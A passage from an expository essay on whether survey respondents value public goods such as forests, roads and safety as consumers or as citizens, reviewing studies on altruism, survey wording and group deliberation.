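|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | Consumer | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Citizen, cost shared | Citizen, cost shared | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Consumer | Citizen, cost shared | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Citizen, cost shared | Consumer | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Consumer | Citizen, paying alone | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Citizen, paying alone | Citizen, paying alone | 40 | 40 | 80 |

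Nyborg works through the case in which the total is 70. The hiker reports p and the teacher reports s, which already includes the hiker's benefit, so the total counts the hiker's 30 euros twice and the teacher's 10 once. If protection cost 50 euros, it would pass the agency's test. Yet both villagers are utilitarians who value protection at 40 euros for the village as a whole, so both would agree that spending 50 on it is a mistake.

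Asking more people would not necessarily solve the problem. The errors in the rows that total 50 and 30 would cancel in a large sample if people's roles were unrelated to how much they stood to gain. But Nyborg suggests that people with a lot to gain may be more likely to take the personal view. Hikers would then tend to answer as consumers and teachers as citizens, and the total would be too high however large the sample. Mixed roles create the same problem for other averages of human judgments, including the ratings developers use to train AI systems.

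The table also shows that a discussion could raise the village's total from 40 to 50 euros without making the teacher or the hiker value the forest more. This happens if the teacher goes in as a consumer and comes out as a citizen who expects to share the cost.

Getting all respondents into one role would help, but the last row shows that they also need to make the same assumption about who pays. Nyborg has another objection to adding up citizens' answers. Cost-benefit analysis is based on aggregating individual well-being, but citizens' answers are opinions about everyone's well-being. Adding them up would produce a social welfare function made of social welfare functions, and it is not clear why decisions should be based on the sum.

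### Counting concern for others twice

Adding up people's answers is also a problem for the one-ranking model. Bergstrom illustrates this with a couple, Alice and Bob, who keep separate budgets and could rent a larger flat for an extra 250 dollars a month. Alice would pay 100 dollars for a study that only she would use, and Bob would pay 100 for a lounge that only he would use. Each would also pay 50 for the other to have that room, because each likes the other to be happy. So they both say the larger flat is worth an extra 150 dollars to them. The total is 300, which is more than the extra rent, so the flat looks worth taking.

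If Alice and Bob take the flat and split the extra rent, each pays 125 dollars for a room they value at 100 dollars, so each is 25 dollars worse off. Alice's affection for Bob makes things worse, because she regrets his loss as well as her own. The 300 dollars included the pleasure each would take in the other's room but not the regret each would feel about the other's rent. Once both are counted, the flat is worth taking only if the extra rent is below 200 dollars, the sum of the private values.

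Here Alice is a *pure altruist*, who cares how well off Bob is as he himself judges it. Whether researchers double count by including her concern for him depends on this. If she instead thought everyone ought to have somewhere to sit in the evening, and didn't care how much money Bob's rent left him, she would pay 125 dollars for a study worth 100 dollars to her and satisfaction about the lounge worth another 50. If Bob felt the same way about her study, both would gain from the move. In this extreme case the right total is 300 dollars. Bergstrom cites work by Jones-Lee on people who care specifically about other people's safety, for whom the right figure lies between the private total and the full one.

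Another kind of altruist enjoys the act of giving. Economists call this a *warm glow*, and Common and colleagues point out that it probably inflates answers. The respondent's answer includes the value of feeling generous as well as the value of the forest, and an agency could provide that feeling without protecting any trees. Sen's commitment, in which people act on principle even when it leaves them worse off, fits standard economics worst. Crowards argues that standard economics can include altruism only by assuming it is ultimately self-interested, which leaves out selfless motives.

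Bergstrom describes a survey in Greensboro, North Carolina, in which Viscusi, Magat and Forrest found that people would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as to reduce it for themselves alone, and about six times as much to reduce it for everyone in the United States. An agency that counted those answers in full would approve many projects that an agency counting only private values would reject.

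Economists disagree about which agency would be right. Milgrom argued for counting only private values, while Hanemann replied that an altruistic reason for valuing something is as legitimate as any other. Bergstrom's results favour Milgrom when altruism is pure. If private values add up to more than the cost, the cost can always be divided in a way that leaves everybody better off. But if they add up to less, everybody might still want the project, because some people would gladly bear a loss for the sake of others. *Non-paternalistic altruism and welfare economics* (Flores, 2002) likewise shows that a test based on selfish benefits can reject good projects.

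For small changes, the private test works better. A rich woman who wants her poor neighbour to be better off can give him money. Once she has given as much as she wants to, her concern for him gives her no further reason to want slightly more forest. Bergstrom proves a general version of this. If no transfer of money could make everyone happier, and preferences and costs have the usual smooth shapes, then no increase in a public good can benefit everyone when its marginal private value is less than its marginal cost.

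Telling respondents to leave out their concern for others would fix only some survey answers. In the village, it would work for the teacher who said 40, because she could drop the hiker's 30 and report her own 10. It would confuse the teacher who said 20, because that figure is her view of a fair charge for everybody and has no separate portion of altruism to remove. Nyborg concludes that such respondents would have to take a different point of view altogether. Bergstrom reports a proposal by Johansson that makes the assumption about payment explicit. Each person would state their own willingness to pay on the understanding that everyone else pays exactly what the project is worth to them privately. A pure altruist would then have no gains or losses to others to consider, and would report a private value. But respondents would have to imagine a tax system that no government has the information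 to run.

### Forests in Australia, deer in Maryland

Blamey, Common and Quiggin (1995), in *Respondents to Contingent Valuation Surveys*, concluded that respondents to an Australian forest survey were acting primarily as citizens, and that the survey therefore did not supply the consumer values that cost-benefit analysis requires. Variables that reflected people's political views explained the answers better than the standard economic variables did. The Resource Assessment Commission, a public body, sent the questionnaires to 5,000 people drawn at random from the electoral roll in New South Wales, Victoria and the Australian Capital Territory, according to Beder (2001), in *Pricing the South-East Forests*.

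We would expect this finding if respondents treated the question as a ballot. But someone who loves forests may support conservationist politics for that reason, so a single taste could explain both the politics and the payment. In a comment the following year, Rolfe and Bennett doubted both that ethical or altruistic concern is a separate citizen value and that researchers could identify such a value if it existed.

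Blamey's doctoral thesis, *Citizens, consumers and contingent valuation*, answers the identification problem more fully by listing likely marks of a citizen's response. Respondents may act altruistically towards others alive today, consider what society gives up by preserving a forest, put collective interests above their own, care whether the decision procedure is fair, or refuse to trade the forest for money at all. A caring consumer could easily show the first and probably the second. Concern about fair procedure is harder to fit into Bergstrom's function, which contains only people's well-being, though an economist could add a term for it.

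Curtis and McConnell (2002), in *The citizen versus consumer hypothesis*, asked whether the distinction changes the figures. They surveyed Maryland households by telephone about deer, which damage crops, gardens and cars but which many people like to see. Of 971 usable interviews, 512 were with people who did not want the deer population to keep growing. Interviewers described a plan to cut the county's deer by 10 per cent, using either sharpshooters or birth control. They asked whether respondents would vote for it if it cost their household a set sum between 15 and 125 dollars in extra state income tax for one year. They then asked whether respondents, considering only themselves, would prefer more deer, and 36 said they would.

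Curtis and McConnell classed these 36 as altruists because they apparently wanted fewer deer for other people's sake. The altruists would pay 90.6 dollars for the plan on average, compared with 98.3 dollars for the other 476. The difference was not statistically significant, and Curtis and McConnell concluded that, at least in this case, it did not matter which kind of preference people had used.

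A sample of 36 altruists is too small to support much of a conclusion. The 90 per cent confidence interval for their average willingness to pay runs from 70.1 to 117.3 dollars, while the interval for everyone else runs from 92.6 to 105.0. These figures are compatible with altruists being willing to pay roughly 30 dollars less than everyone else, or roughly 15 dollars more.

The other 476 were not a group of consumers, either. As Curtis and McConnell acknowledge, a gardener who wanted fewer deer both for her own roses and for her neighbours' safety would have answered the two questions consistently and been counted among them. When Miller and colleagues asked people how they had answered a survey about fresh water, most said they had answered as citizens, including most of those given the consumer version. If Marylanders were similar, Curtis and McConnell were largely comparing citizens with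 other citizens. Some of the 36 may just have misheard a question that reversed the direction of an earlier one.

If the classification is right, however, these 36 people would personally have preferred more deer. If they were consumers who cared only about themselves, they should have offered nothing for a plan to remove some, yet their average answer was about 90 dollars. This is good evidence, though from a small group, that people consider others when they answer payment questions. It doesn't show whether they do so as citizens or as consumers who care about others.

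Curtis and McConnell think that no survey can settle this, because the two models are "observationally equivalent". They are right about a person's answer to a single question, since any sum that a citizen reaches by maximising W could also come from a consumer whose U has the same shape. They conclude that agencies can therefore use the sums in cost-benefit analysis, except where the altruism is pure, as with Alice and Bob. That is a large exception, because we cannot tell from a tax vote which kind of altruism motivated it.

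Equal average answers from citizens and consumers don't show that the roles don't matter, because Nyborg's model also predicts equal averages here. A vote on a state tax suggests that everybody will pay. A utilitarian who expects that, and thinks other people are much like her, would state the same amount in either role. The answers would differ in a survey that people understood as a request for individual donations.

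A survey of visitors to Dalby Forest in Yorkshire came closer to observing two rankings in the same people. *Preferences and Multiple Use Forest Management* (Van Rensburg, Mill and colleagues, 2004) reports that 502 visitors rated features such as birds, fungi and dead wood by how important each was to them personally, and then by how important it was to society, with future generations in mind. The social ratings gave more weight to features with little visual appeal. Estimates of willingness to pay barely changed when the researchers used the social ratings instead of the personal ones to predict it. This similarity is less informative than it seems, because visitors answered only one version of the payment question, so both estimates had to fit the same set of yes and no answers.

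The ratings show that people can tell the two viewpoints apart when asked to. But Bergstrom's altruist could do that too, by reporting v when asked about herself and U when asked about everyone.

A person with a single ranking must choose the same way whenever the outcomes and everyone's payments are the same, whether the question resembles a purchase or a ballot. A person with two rankings may choose timber in one setting and forest in the other, and Nyborg notes that this person's choices as a whole may then be inconsistent even though each ranking is orderly. The Maryland survey could not detect such a reversal because it put the payment question to everyone as a vote. Detecting one requires an experiment that changes the role and holds the rest fixed, which the Finnish forest questionnaires partly did. An economist could still keep a single function by supposing that people enjoy behaving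 like good citizens when they vote, but that function would rank the same forest and the same tax differently in different settings, which Nyborg's model already assumes.

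## Can wording alone switch people from one role to the other?

To tell how discussion changes people's answers, researchers first need to know how the wording of the question changes them. The Finnish forest survey helps here because Ovaskainen and Kniivilä varied the question without any group discussion. They posted 2,400 questionnaires to people aged 18 to 75 in North Karelia, the province around Ilomantsi, sending each of three versions to 800 people. About 58 per cent replied. One version asked people to answer as consumers and another as citizens. The third added some economic facts to the citizen version, such as how many forestry jobs would follow if protection ended and how much nature tourism might lose.

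| | Consumer | Citizen | Citizen, with economic facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the first sum named | 20% | 36% | 36% |
| Refused it | 61% | 37% | 34% |
| Did not know or would not vote | 19% | 27% | 30% |
| Would pay nothing at all | 45% | 24% | 28% |
| Mean willingness to pay, euros a year | 41.7 | 87.3 | 101.3 |
| Median willingness to pay, euros a year | 8.1 | 68.1 | 72.5 |

The citizen wording at least doubled the mean and raised the median more than eightfold. The economic facts made no significant difference, perhaps because local people already knew them or because the effects on timber and tourism cancelled each other out.

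The medians differ so much more than the means because of the people who would pay nothing. To allow for them, Ovaskainen and Kniivilä used a *spike model*, which puts a lump of probability at zero and spreads the rest over positive sums. The probability that a person's willingness to pay is no more than A euros is

P(WTP ≤ A) = 1 / (1 + exp(α − βA)), for A ≥ 0,

where α and β are numbers estimated from the answers. The share of zeros is then 1 / (1 + exp(α)), the median is α / β if fewer than half the answers are zeros, and the mean is ln(1 + exp(α)) / β. In the consumer version the model put 46 per cent of people at zero, so the person in the middle was only just willing to pay anything. Dividing each mean by the estimated share of people who would pay something gives about 78 euros per payer in the consumer version and 118 in the first citizen version. So the citizen wording brought in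 more payers and also raised what they would pay. The extra payers account for roughly a third of the difference between the two means.

A difference of this size could change a decision. Ovaskainen and Kniivilä put the cost of forgoing development at about 10 euros per person per year. They estimate that most people would accept that charge if asked as citizens, but most would refuse it if asked as consumers.

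### What else changed in the Finnish survey

The citizen versions asked people to vote instead of pay, so they changed the act as well as the role. Both kinds of question mentioned a tax, but a vote makes it more obvious that everybody else will pay too. Someone who thinks only of their own household may refuse to pay for a forest alone, because one household's money will not save it, but still accept a tax that raises enough to do so. Ovaskainen and Kniivilä recommend that later surveys specify how people would share the cost.

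The consumer question also drew more protests, which made up about 14 per cent of its answers, compared with 4 or 5 per cent in the citizen versions. The most common complaints were that nobody can measure the benefits of conservation in money and that the question was not credible. Ovaskainen and Kniivilä left protesters and undecided people out of their estimates, which removed about a third of each group. If the protesters were mostly people who cared about the forest and disliked being told to think only of themselves, leaving them out made the consumer mean too low. This does not explain the whole effect, because the gap between 20 and 36 per cent in the first row of the table includes everyone.

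There are at least two explanations for this large effect of wording. People may have switched from expressing a private want to making a public judgment, or they may have kept the same preferences but changed their minds about who else would pay.

### Eight ways to ask about a faster commute

Mouter and Chorus came closer to changing one thing at a time. They split 719 Dutch car commuters into eight groups of about 90, gave each group a different wording, and offered all of them the same time savings at equivalent costs. The figures below are the amounts people would spend to save a minute of travel.

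| What the respondent judged | Source of the money | Cents per minute saved |
|---|---|---|
| A faster route to work | Own income | 5.0 |
| A wider road on the way to work | Own income | 3.2 |
| The same road | Existing taxes | 10.3 |
| The same road, with 100,000 users mentioned | Existing taxes | 10.8 |
| The same, as a one-off cost per taxpayer | Existing taxes | 11.1 |
| The same, from taxes the respondent had paid | Existing taxes | 12.8 |
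| A road the respondent never uses, one-off cost | Existing taxes | 7.5 |
| The same unused road, personal contribution | Own income | 1.1 |

(In the last four rows people saw a single sum in euros. Mouter and Chorus chose these sums so that one euro per taxpayer paid for about as much as one cent per trip.)

They conclude that people value time more highly as citizens, since the figure for a tax-funded road is about twice the figure for a faster route. But the results for the intermediate wording suggest a narrower explanation. When people chose a policy instead of a route but still paid from their own income, the value of time fell slightly, though the change was not statistically significant. It more than tripled when the money came from taxes the government had already collected.

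People who think only about their own commute could produce that increase. If they pay 60 cents for the road out of their income, they give up 60 cents of groceries, whereas if the money comes from existing taxes, they give up some other government project, which they may not want much. They can sensibly accept a higher price when existing taxes cover it, without considering the common good.

Mouter and Chorus argue against this. In their statistical model, the weight on cost was almost the same for the tax-funded road as for the faster route, while the weight on time was nearly twice as high for the tax-funded road. They infer that people were as careful with public money as with their own. However, the weight on cost was about a third lower for the tax-funded road than for the same road paid for from income. Weights in this kind of model also shrink when a group's answers are more erratic,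 so both comparisons between groups are risky.

Mentioning the 100,000 other users made almost no difference. Nyborg's model predicts this result even if people were answering as citizens. The question multiplied both the cost and the benefit by the number of travellers, so a utilitarian who thinks other commuters are much like her would accept the same price per minute as before.

### Minutes against deaths

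Mouter, van Cranenburgh and van Wee (2017), in *Do individuals have different preferences as consumer and citizen?*, ran five experiments on how people trade travel time against safety. Across the five, people gave substantially more weight to safety, relative to travel time, when they answered as citizens. Nisa (2018) describes the designs in a master's thesis, *Scrutinizing consumer-citizen duality towards safety and travel time trade-offs*. In one experiment, people chose between two routes that differed in travel time and in the number of deaths per year. In another, they recommended one of two such routes to the government. Neither of these questions involved any payment, so a difference between them can't be explained by people spending tax money more readily than their own.

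In a follow-up, Mouter and colleagues had the same people choose both as drivers and as citizens and then explain their choices. They sorted the explanations into ten reasons, half of which concern how big the risk is. As drivers, people thought the danger to any one person was trivial, that their own risk was below average, that they could control it, or that they would never notice in real life which road was safer. They were also more cautious when choosing for other people.

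A person's beliefs about her own risk can make her answers as a consumer and as a citizen differ, even if her values stay the same. Suppose 80,000 people use a road and a safer design would prevent two deaths a year. The average driver's yearly risk of death would fall by 1 in 40,000. A driver who believes she is twice as safe as average will count the reduction as 1 in 80,000, and will give up about half as many minutes for the safer road as she would if she thought her risk was average. If the government asks for her advice, she has to consider the average driver's reduction of 1 in 40,000.

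The other five reasons are about what governments ought to do. Some people said that the government has a duty of care for the road network, while drivers are responsible for their own travel times. Others said that the government should build safer roads because drivers choose fast ones, or that safe roads leave drivers free to take the fastest route without worrying. These people were answering a question about public duty that choosing a route does not raise, as Sagoff's argument would lead us to expect. So the wording in these experiments changed what some people took the risk to be and made others think about what the government owes to drivers. A researcher who sees only the choices can't separate these two effects.

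Nisa then made the comparison with motorbike taxi users in Jakarta. When people chose between rides that differed in fare, travel time and casualties, they would accept 5.9 extra minutes to prevent one casualty a year. When the fare was left out, they would accept 12.5 minutes. When they chose between speed-limit policies as citizens, they would accept 16.7 minutes. Removing the fare therefore raised the figure more than changing the role did. The citizen figure is less reliable, because travel time had no significant effect in the first version of the citizen model.

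### Voting for one egg and buying another

Real votes and purchases show a similar gap. Californians voted overwhelmingly for a ballot measure against eggs from battery cages while those were the eggs they bought most. The agricultural economists Jayson Lusk and Bailey Norwood discussed the case in 2011, and Mouter, Ojeda Cabral and colleagues (2019) give two possible explanations in *The value of travel time, noise pollution, recreation and biodiversity*. People may value the welfare of hens differently when voting and when shopping, or they may value it the same but vote for the ban because a law makes everybody act together.

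The second explanation is the free-rider problem, as with Sagoff's disposable bottles. A shopper who switches to cage-free eggs on her own pays more and helps hardly any hens, so the same preferences can lead her to buy the cheap eggs and vote for the ban.

Differences in who was counted, and how heavily, could also explain the gap between the Californian vote and egg sales. The voters and the shoppers were not all the same people, and a ballot counts each voter once, while sales figures give more weight to households that eat a lot of eggs. The case proves that sales are a poor guide to how people will vote, but not that anybody has one ranking as a citizen and another as a consumer.

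A better test would offer the same product privately and publicly. *The value of safety or the value of the good?* (Andersson Järnberg, Andrén and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test, a Swedish web survey with 2,667 complete answers. One product was a phone app that warns cars about nearby cyclists and pedestrians. Some people said what they would pay to buy it, and others said how much extra tax they would pay so that everyone could download it free. For an app that halved the risk of a serious accident, those asked as buyers would pay 7.86 kronor a month on average, and those asked as taxpayers would pay 10.77.

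The difference comes from people who would pay nothing. They made up 54 per cent of answers about the private app and 38 per cent of answers about the public one. Those who would pay something offered almost identical sums, 17.04 and 17.49 kronor. People may be more willing to contribute when the benefit is general, or some may not want another app themselves but be glad for others to have it.

For two other kinds of protection, people instead favoured the private version. They would pay 18.82 kronor for better lights on their bicycle, helmet or clothes but 12.92 for better lighting on public paths, and they preferred studded tyres or shoes to public anti-slip treatment. Earlier studies had usually found that people pay more for private safety than for public safety. Andersson Järnberg and colleagues point out that such comparisons tend to change the product along with the provider. A bicycle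 lamp, unlike a street lamp, goes wherever its owner goes. None of this tested an instruction to think as a citizen, but it is a reason not to assume that a public question always produces the larger sum.

### When people ignore the instruction

Miller and colleagues gave one group in Canterbury, New Zealand, a consumer version of a choice experiment about fresh water and another group a citizen version. They found no statistical evidence that willingness to pay differed between the groups. But in a follow-up question, even most of the consumer group said they had answered as citizens.

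The New Zealand result shows that telling people to answer as consumers may not make them do it. *Assessing values for multiple and conflicting uses of freshwater* (2014), a thesis that reports what appears to be the same survey, suggests from the result that researchers could use either point of view. But if people described their answers correctly, the survey compared two groups of citizens, so it can't show that the roles don't matter. Similarly, a drug trial in which most of the placebo group also took the drug could find no effect even if the drug worked.

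We should treat answers to the follow-up question with caution, because "I was thinking of the community" is a flattering thing to say about oneself. Still, people had good reason to take the public view. They were trading off the ecological health of rivers, swimming, Māori cultural values and local jobs, and they would pay through their rates, a local property tax. A single instruction to think of themselves had to counteract all of that. The Finnish consumer version put more emphasis on the personal view, with "solely" in the introduction and "personally" in the question, and it replaced the vote with a payment. These differences may be why it worked better, but the two surveys differ in too many ways to be sure.

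### Switch or mixture

Ovaskainen and Kniivilä concluded that answers to both the consumer and citizen versions mixed private benefits with public judgments, so wording did not fully separate the two roles. People who wanted public decisions to give more weight to the environment than to the economy were more likely to accept the charge in both. Holding this view multiplied the odds of acceptance by about 3.9 in the consumer version and 3.6 in the citizen versions. Income also predicted acceptance in both, but its coefficient was more than twice as large in the consumer version.

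This is suggestive, but weaker than it looks. People with green opinions probably also enjoy forests more, so those opinions could predict a purely private benefit. And people given the citizen version were told to consider their own welfare "as well as the whole society", so their answers mixed the two, as instructed.

The Dutch commuters provide cleaner evidence. In two of the wordings, the government would spend existing taxes on a road with 100,000 daily users, and the only important difference was whether the respondent was one of them. An impartial judge should give the same answer to both, because the same number of people save the same time at the same cost. But Mouter and Chorus found a statistically significant fall in the value of a minute, from 11.1 to 7.5, when the respondent did not use the road. About a third of the value people reported in this citizen setting therefore depended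 on their own benefit. People also showed some concern for others when spending their own income, since they would contribute 1.1 cents per minute to a road they would never use.

These averages fit two kinds of mixture. Perhaps a third of the group thought only of themselves and the rest were impartial, or perhaps everyone gave their own commute some extra weight. To tell which, researchers would have to look at each person's answers under both wordings, as Mouter and colleagues did with safety.

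Wording probably matters most when people have little personal stake. Ovaskainen and Kniivilä cite a 1996 experiment by Ajzen, Brown and Rosenthal in which, when a public good had little personal relevance, people would pay more for it after a prompt to think altruistically than after one to think of themselves. A forest that nearly half of respondents would pay nothing for on their own account fits that description well. Wording matters less when the subject already seems a public matter, as the rivers of Canterbury did, because most people already answer as citizens and a prompt to do so adds nothing.

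So any test of discussion has to keep the question exactly the same. If the organisers near Ilomantsi ask people on Friday what the forest is worth to their household, and on Sunday how they would vote, the average could double even if nobody discussed the forest in between.

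## Does group discussion make people answer as citizens?

The organisers of eight deliberative polls in Texas asked participants the same questions before and after discussion. State regulators required electricity companies to consider customers' preferences when planning supplies, but few customers had thought much about the subject. Between 1996 and 1998, eight companies therefore each brought together about 200 customers and paid them to spend up to a weekend on it. Luskin, Fishkin and Plane (1999), in *Deliberative Polling and Policy Outcomes*, report that environmentalists, the oil industry, shareholders and consumer groups all accepted the briefing materials as fair. Participants talked in groups of 12 to 20, and answered the questions by telephone beforehand and on paper afterwards.

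The share of participants willing to pay something extra for goals such as more wind or solar power rose from 52 per cent before the discussion to 84 per cent afterwards. According to Luskin and colleagues, companies made large investments in West Texas wind power as a direct result of the polls.

The polls had no control group, so we don't know how the answers of people who stayed at home would have changed. Luskin and colleagues point out that there was no major news about electricity at the time that might have changed them. A bigger worry is that, on average, fewer than 8 per cent of the people whom interviewers tried to reach took part. Those who came had initially answered the payment and policy questions much like the other people interviewed, but most of those contacted never gave an interview. People who will give up a weekend to discuss electricity may be unusually open to appeals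 to the public good.

### Cheaper than expected, or more generous?

Luskin and colleagues surmise that many participants learned they could get what they already wanted for less than they had thought. A couple of extra dollars a month per customer could pay for a good deal of wind power or energy efficiency. This is a same-construct explanation because participants would still be answering as consumers, like a shopper who decides to buy a coat she likes after learning that it costs 40 dollars instead of 400.

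Three of the polls asked nearly identical questions about what mattered in planning electricity supplies. The average ratings before and after discussion, on a scale from 0 to 10, show more precisely what changed:

| How important is it to... | Corpus Christi | Abilene | Shreveport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce pollution | 8.9 → 9.3 | 8.8 → 8.9 | 9.1 → 9.1 |
| Reduce pollution, even if expensive | 6.9 → 8.0 | 6.7 → 7.5 | 7.0 → 7.7 |
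| Meet everyone's basic needs | 8.5 → 8.5 | 8.7 → 8.9 | 8.9 → 8.8 |
| Meet basic needs, even if expensive | 6.3 → 7.0 | 6.8 → 7.6 | 6.8 → 7.5 |
| Use the cheapest fuel | 8.7 → 7.6 | 8.7 → 7.3 | 8.6 → 7.2 |
| Use renewables | 9.0 → 8.6 | 9.3 → 9.0 | 9.3 → 8.6 |

Participants already rated clean air and affordable power for the poor as very important, so those ratings had little room to rise. But they became more willing to accept costs for both. An overall measure of concern for equity and basic needs rose by only 0.02 or 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

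The fall in the last row supports the explanation that people were learning. Participants learned that relying heavily on renewables would be very costly at the time and perhaps unreliable, so they gave renewables a lower priority while becoming more willing to pay for some. The "even if expensive" rows are harder to explain this way, because people were already asked to assume a high cost. But after a weekend of hearing about costs of a few dollars a month, they may have taken "expensive" to mean a smaller sum.

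Two of the three researchers later favoured a different interpretation. Wang, Fishkin and Luskin (2020), in *Does Deliberation Increase Public‐Spiritedness?*, returned to the data from seven of the Texas service areas and found that participants had become more willing to pay for renewable energy, conservation, and making sure everyone's basic needs were met. They take this as evidence of greater public spirit, meaning support for policies that benefit the community even at some possible cost to oneself. The questionnaires were confidential, so participants did not have to look generous in front of their groups.

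The result for basic needs is the best evidence for this interpretation. A customer who can easily pay her own bill gains little when the company helps someone who cannot. Her greater willingness to pay therefore suggests more concern for others, unless she has learned that helping them costs less than she thought.

But in the 1999 analysis, only 28 per cent of the questions about willingness to pay showed a statistically significant change, the lowest share for any type of question. With about 200 people in each poll, the researchers could have missed some modest changes. Still, if discussion had made people generally more willing to make sacrifices for the community, we would expect more of these answers to change.

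Participants may also have changed their minds about who else would pay, as people may have done in the Finnish forest survey. A customer might have imagined paying alone when she answered by telephone, then imagined everyone paying after a weekend considering the company's plans.

Wang and colleagues may be right that public spirit grew, but the Texas data cannot distinguish this from learning about costs or about other people's payments. Even if public spirit did grow, people could have become more altruistic without switching to a citizen's judgment, since Bergstrom's altruist has a single set of preferences that includes other people's welfare.

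### Separating discussion from the rest of the weekend

Besides discussing the issues, participants in a deliberative poll read briefing materials, talk to their families beforehand, and listen to experts. A poll around New Haven, Connecticut, in March 2002 separated the effects of the formal sessions from those of the preparation. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, by Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, reports that 132 local residents discussed two subjects, the future of the local airport and whether towns should share tax revenue from new businesses. The organisers chose at random which groups would discuss the airport first and which would start with revenue sharing. Everyone answered the questions again after the first session, when each half had discussed only one subject.

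The formal sessions clearly changed opinions on revenue sharing. Farrar and colleagues used a scale from −1 to 1 to measure support for voluntary or state-encouraged sharing, as opposed to each town keeping control of its own revenue. Support rose by 0.313 among people who had just discussed revenue sharing and fell by 0.012 among people who had discussed the airport. When the second group then discussed revenue sharing, their support rose by 0.318. Opinions on the airport changed less, and mostly before the first session. The region's most widely circulated daily newspaper had run 74 articles about the airport in the previous year and had mentioned revenue sharing only seven times, so people had probably thought about the airport already.

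Involve's *The impact of deliberation on empathy and common interest* lists both Texas and New Haven as cases in which participants became more considerate of other people's needs. Sharing revenue sounds public-spirited, since a town with many new businesses would give some of the proceeds to its neighbours, but participants may have learned that it was possible and sensible for their own town. Among those who had just discussed revenue sharing, correct answers to factual questions about it rose from about 24 to 64 per cent. Participants also became less inclined to make it compulsory, compared with leaving it voluntary or encouraging it.

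Farrar and colleagues suggest a way to tell these explanations apart. People's income, age and other circumstances should predict their opinions better after discussion if it helps them see their own interests more clearly, and less well if they start to think about the public interest. In an earlier, related analysis in Texas, Luskin and colleagues found that income, education and the size of people's electricity bills explained very little of the change in six policy attitudes. So the link between circumstances and opinions hardly changed, which doesn't particularly favour either explanation.

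Both polls also leave open whether people need to talk at all, since someone who reads the same material and thinks hard about it at home might reach the same view. Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues tested this in 2017 with 402 people from the states of two US senators (*Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*). All had access to the same material on immigration reform. Some discussed it online in small groups, some worked through the same options and drawbacks alone, and a third group was free to skip the material. Compared with the third group, answers across 41 questions were 5.8 percentage points higher in the discussion groups and 3.3 points higher among people who had reflected alone. Higher answers usually meant a better experience or outcome.

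Discussion had its biggest advantage over private reflection in how people felt about the session, how far they thought they had changed their minds, and how enthusiastic they felt about the issue. It did not teach them more facts. Quiz scores rose by 4 points after discussion and by 7 after private reflection, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results from Minozzi and colleagues therefore suggest that discussion does something that private reflection does not. But the study did not measure whether people had put the public's interests ahead of their own.

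### Ten minutes of chat about money

In *How group deliberation shapes distributional preferences*, Ferreira, Schokkaert and Tarroux (2026) measured this more directly, because some of their participants had to give up money to benefit others. In Lyon in 2019, they formed groups of five, mostly students, and randomly gave each member a position from rich to poor. Members then privately ranked seven ways of dividing money among the five. The most unequal division paid them 26.50, 16, 11, 5 and 1.50 euros. The most equal paid everyone 11 euros but reduced the total from 60 euros to 55. The two rich members received less under equality, the two poor members received more, and the middle member always received 11 euros. Any member's private ranking might decide the payments, so people had a reason to answer honestly.

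Next, 175 participants chatted in writing with their groups for ten minutes. The other 65 were told how many members of their group had preferred each division, and spent ten minutes alone writing about the arguments for and against. Everybody then ranked the divisions again, and then a third time as members of a new group they had not talked with.

The share of people who most preferred complete equality rose from 46 to 65 per cent after the chat, then fell to 55 per cent in the new groups. Ferreira and colleagues also scored each person's whole ranking. A score of 0 means that the person always preferred the more unequal division, and a score of 1 means that they always preferred the more equal one. These are the averages for people who chatted:

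| Position | Before discussion | After discussion | In a new group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Middle | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Poor | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Everyone | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

The average for people who had thought about it alone rose only from 0.52 to 0.57. Rich members in that condition hardly moved, from 0.08 to 0.12, although the instructions encouraged them to consider various points of view. The middle members moved more, from 0.56 to 0.71. There were only 13 of them, but their answers suggest that people with no money at stake can change their minds without discussion.

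Ferreira and colleagues used the third ranking to separate three possible causes. *Social identity* is attachment to the group. *Persuasion* is the effect of other people's arguments. *Social comparison* is the wish to look as decent as others, in one's own eyes or theirs, after learning what they chose or plan to choose. The researchers assumed that attachment ends when the group breaks up, whereas persuasion and comparison last. On that assumption, the fall between the second and third rankings measures identity. The change among people who thought alone measures comparison, and persuasion accounts for the rest:

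total 0.190 = identity 0.091 + comparison 0.045 + persuasion 0.054.

Attachment to the group therefore explains about half of the overall change. It explains nearly three-quarters of the change among rich members (0.228 of 0.312) but almost none among middle members, whose change comes from some combination of persuasion and comparison.

The separate estimates for comparison and persuasion are too imprecise to rule out zero, although their sum is clearly positive. Some of the effect attributed to attachment could also be persuasion. A rich member might be convinced by a poor member's case for equality, but then need to hear it again from the poor members of the new group. In their chats, groups made an average of 5.5 arguments about equality or fairness and only 0.5 about the total amount of money. Groups that made more arguments about equality or fairness shifted further towards equality,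 up to a point.

The middle members had nothing to gain or lose, so they were already judging what was best for other people before the discussion. Their answers then changed and stayed changed in a new group. Their later answers look like more considered responses to the same question, as the same-construct reading would predict.

The rich members are a better test of whether people switch roles, because they began by choosing much as self-interested consumers would. Discussion changed their answers the most, but they largely went back to their original answers when they joined four strangers. If they had come to see equality as fair, as citizens might, they would have no obvious reason to think it less fair when sharing the money with different people. So they seem mainly to have become more generous towards the people they had talked to.

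If settings determine roles, the chat could have created a public setting that ended when people joined a new group. That would explain why the rich members went back to their earlier answers. But it would also mean that they took on a public role only toward the four people they had talked to. A forest survey needs much more than that if it is to collect judgments about everyone the decision affects.

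A person answering as a citizen could also choose an unequal division. If she wanted the five members to have as much money as possible in total, she would choose the most unequal division, whatever her own position.

### Moving towards the middle

In Lyon, people stated their preferences privately, but many real groups have to agree on a decision. Jachimowicz and Puppe (2025), in *Deliberation in Group Decisions*, asked 216 people in Germany to divide ten points, worth half a euro each, between themselves and a local refugee organisation. Participants first decided alone, then chatted for up to 15 minutes in groups of three and voted on how much to keep, and finally decided alone again. Some groups combined people who had first made similar choices, and others were mixed.

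Discussion among selfish people made them less selfish, although discussion among like-minded people is often thought to make them more extreme. In groups made up entirely of selfish people, meaning those who had kept more than six points, the average amount kept fell from 9.04 points to 7.19, then rose to 8.58 when they decided alone. For selfish people in mixed groups, the average fell from 8.81 to 6.52, then rose to 8.45.

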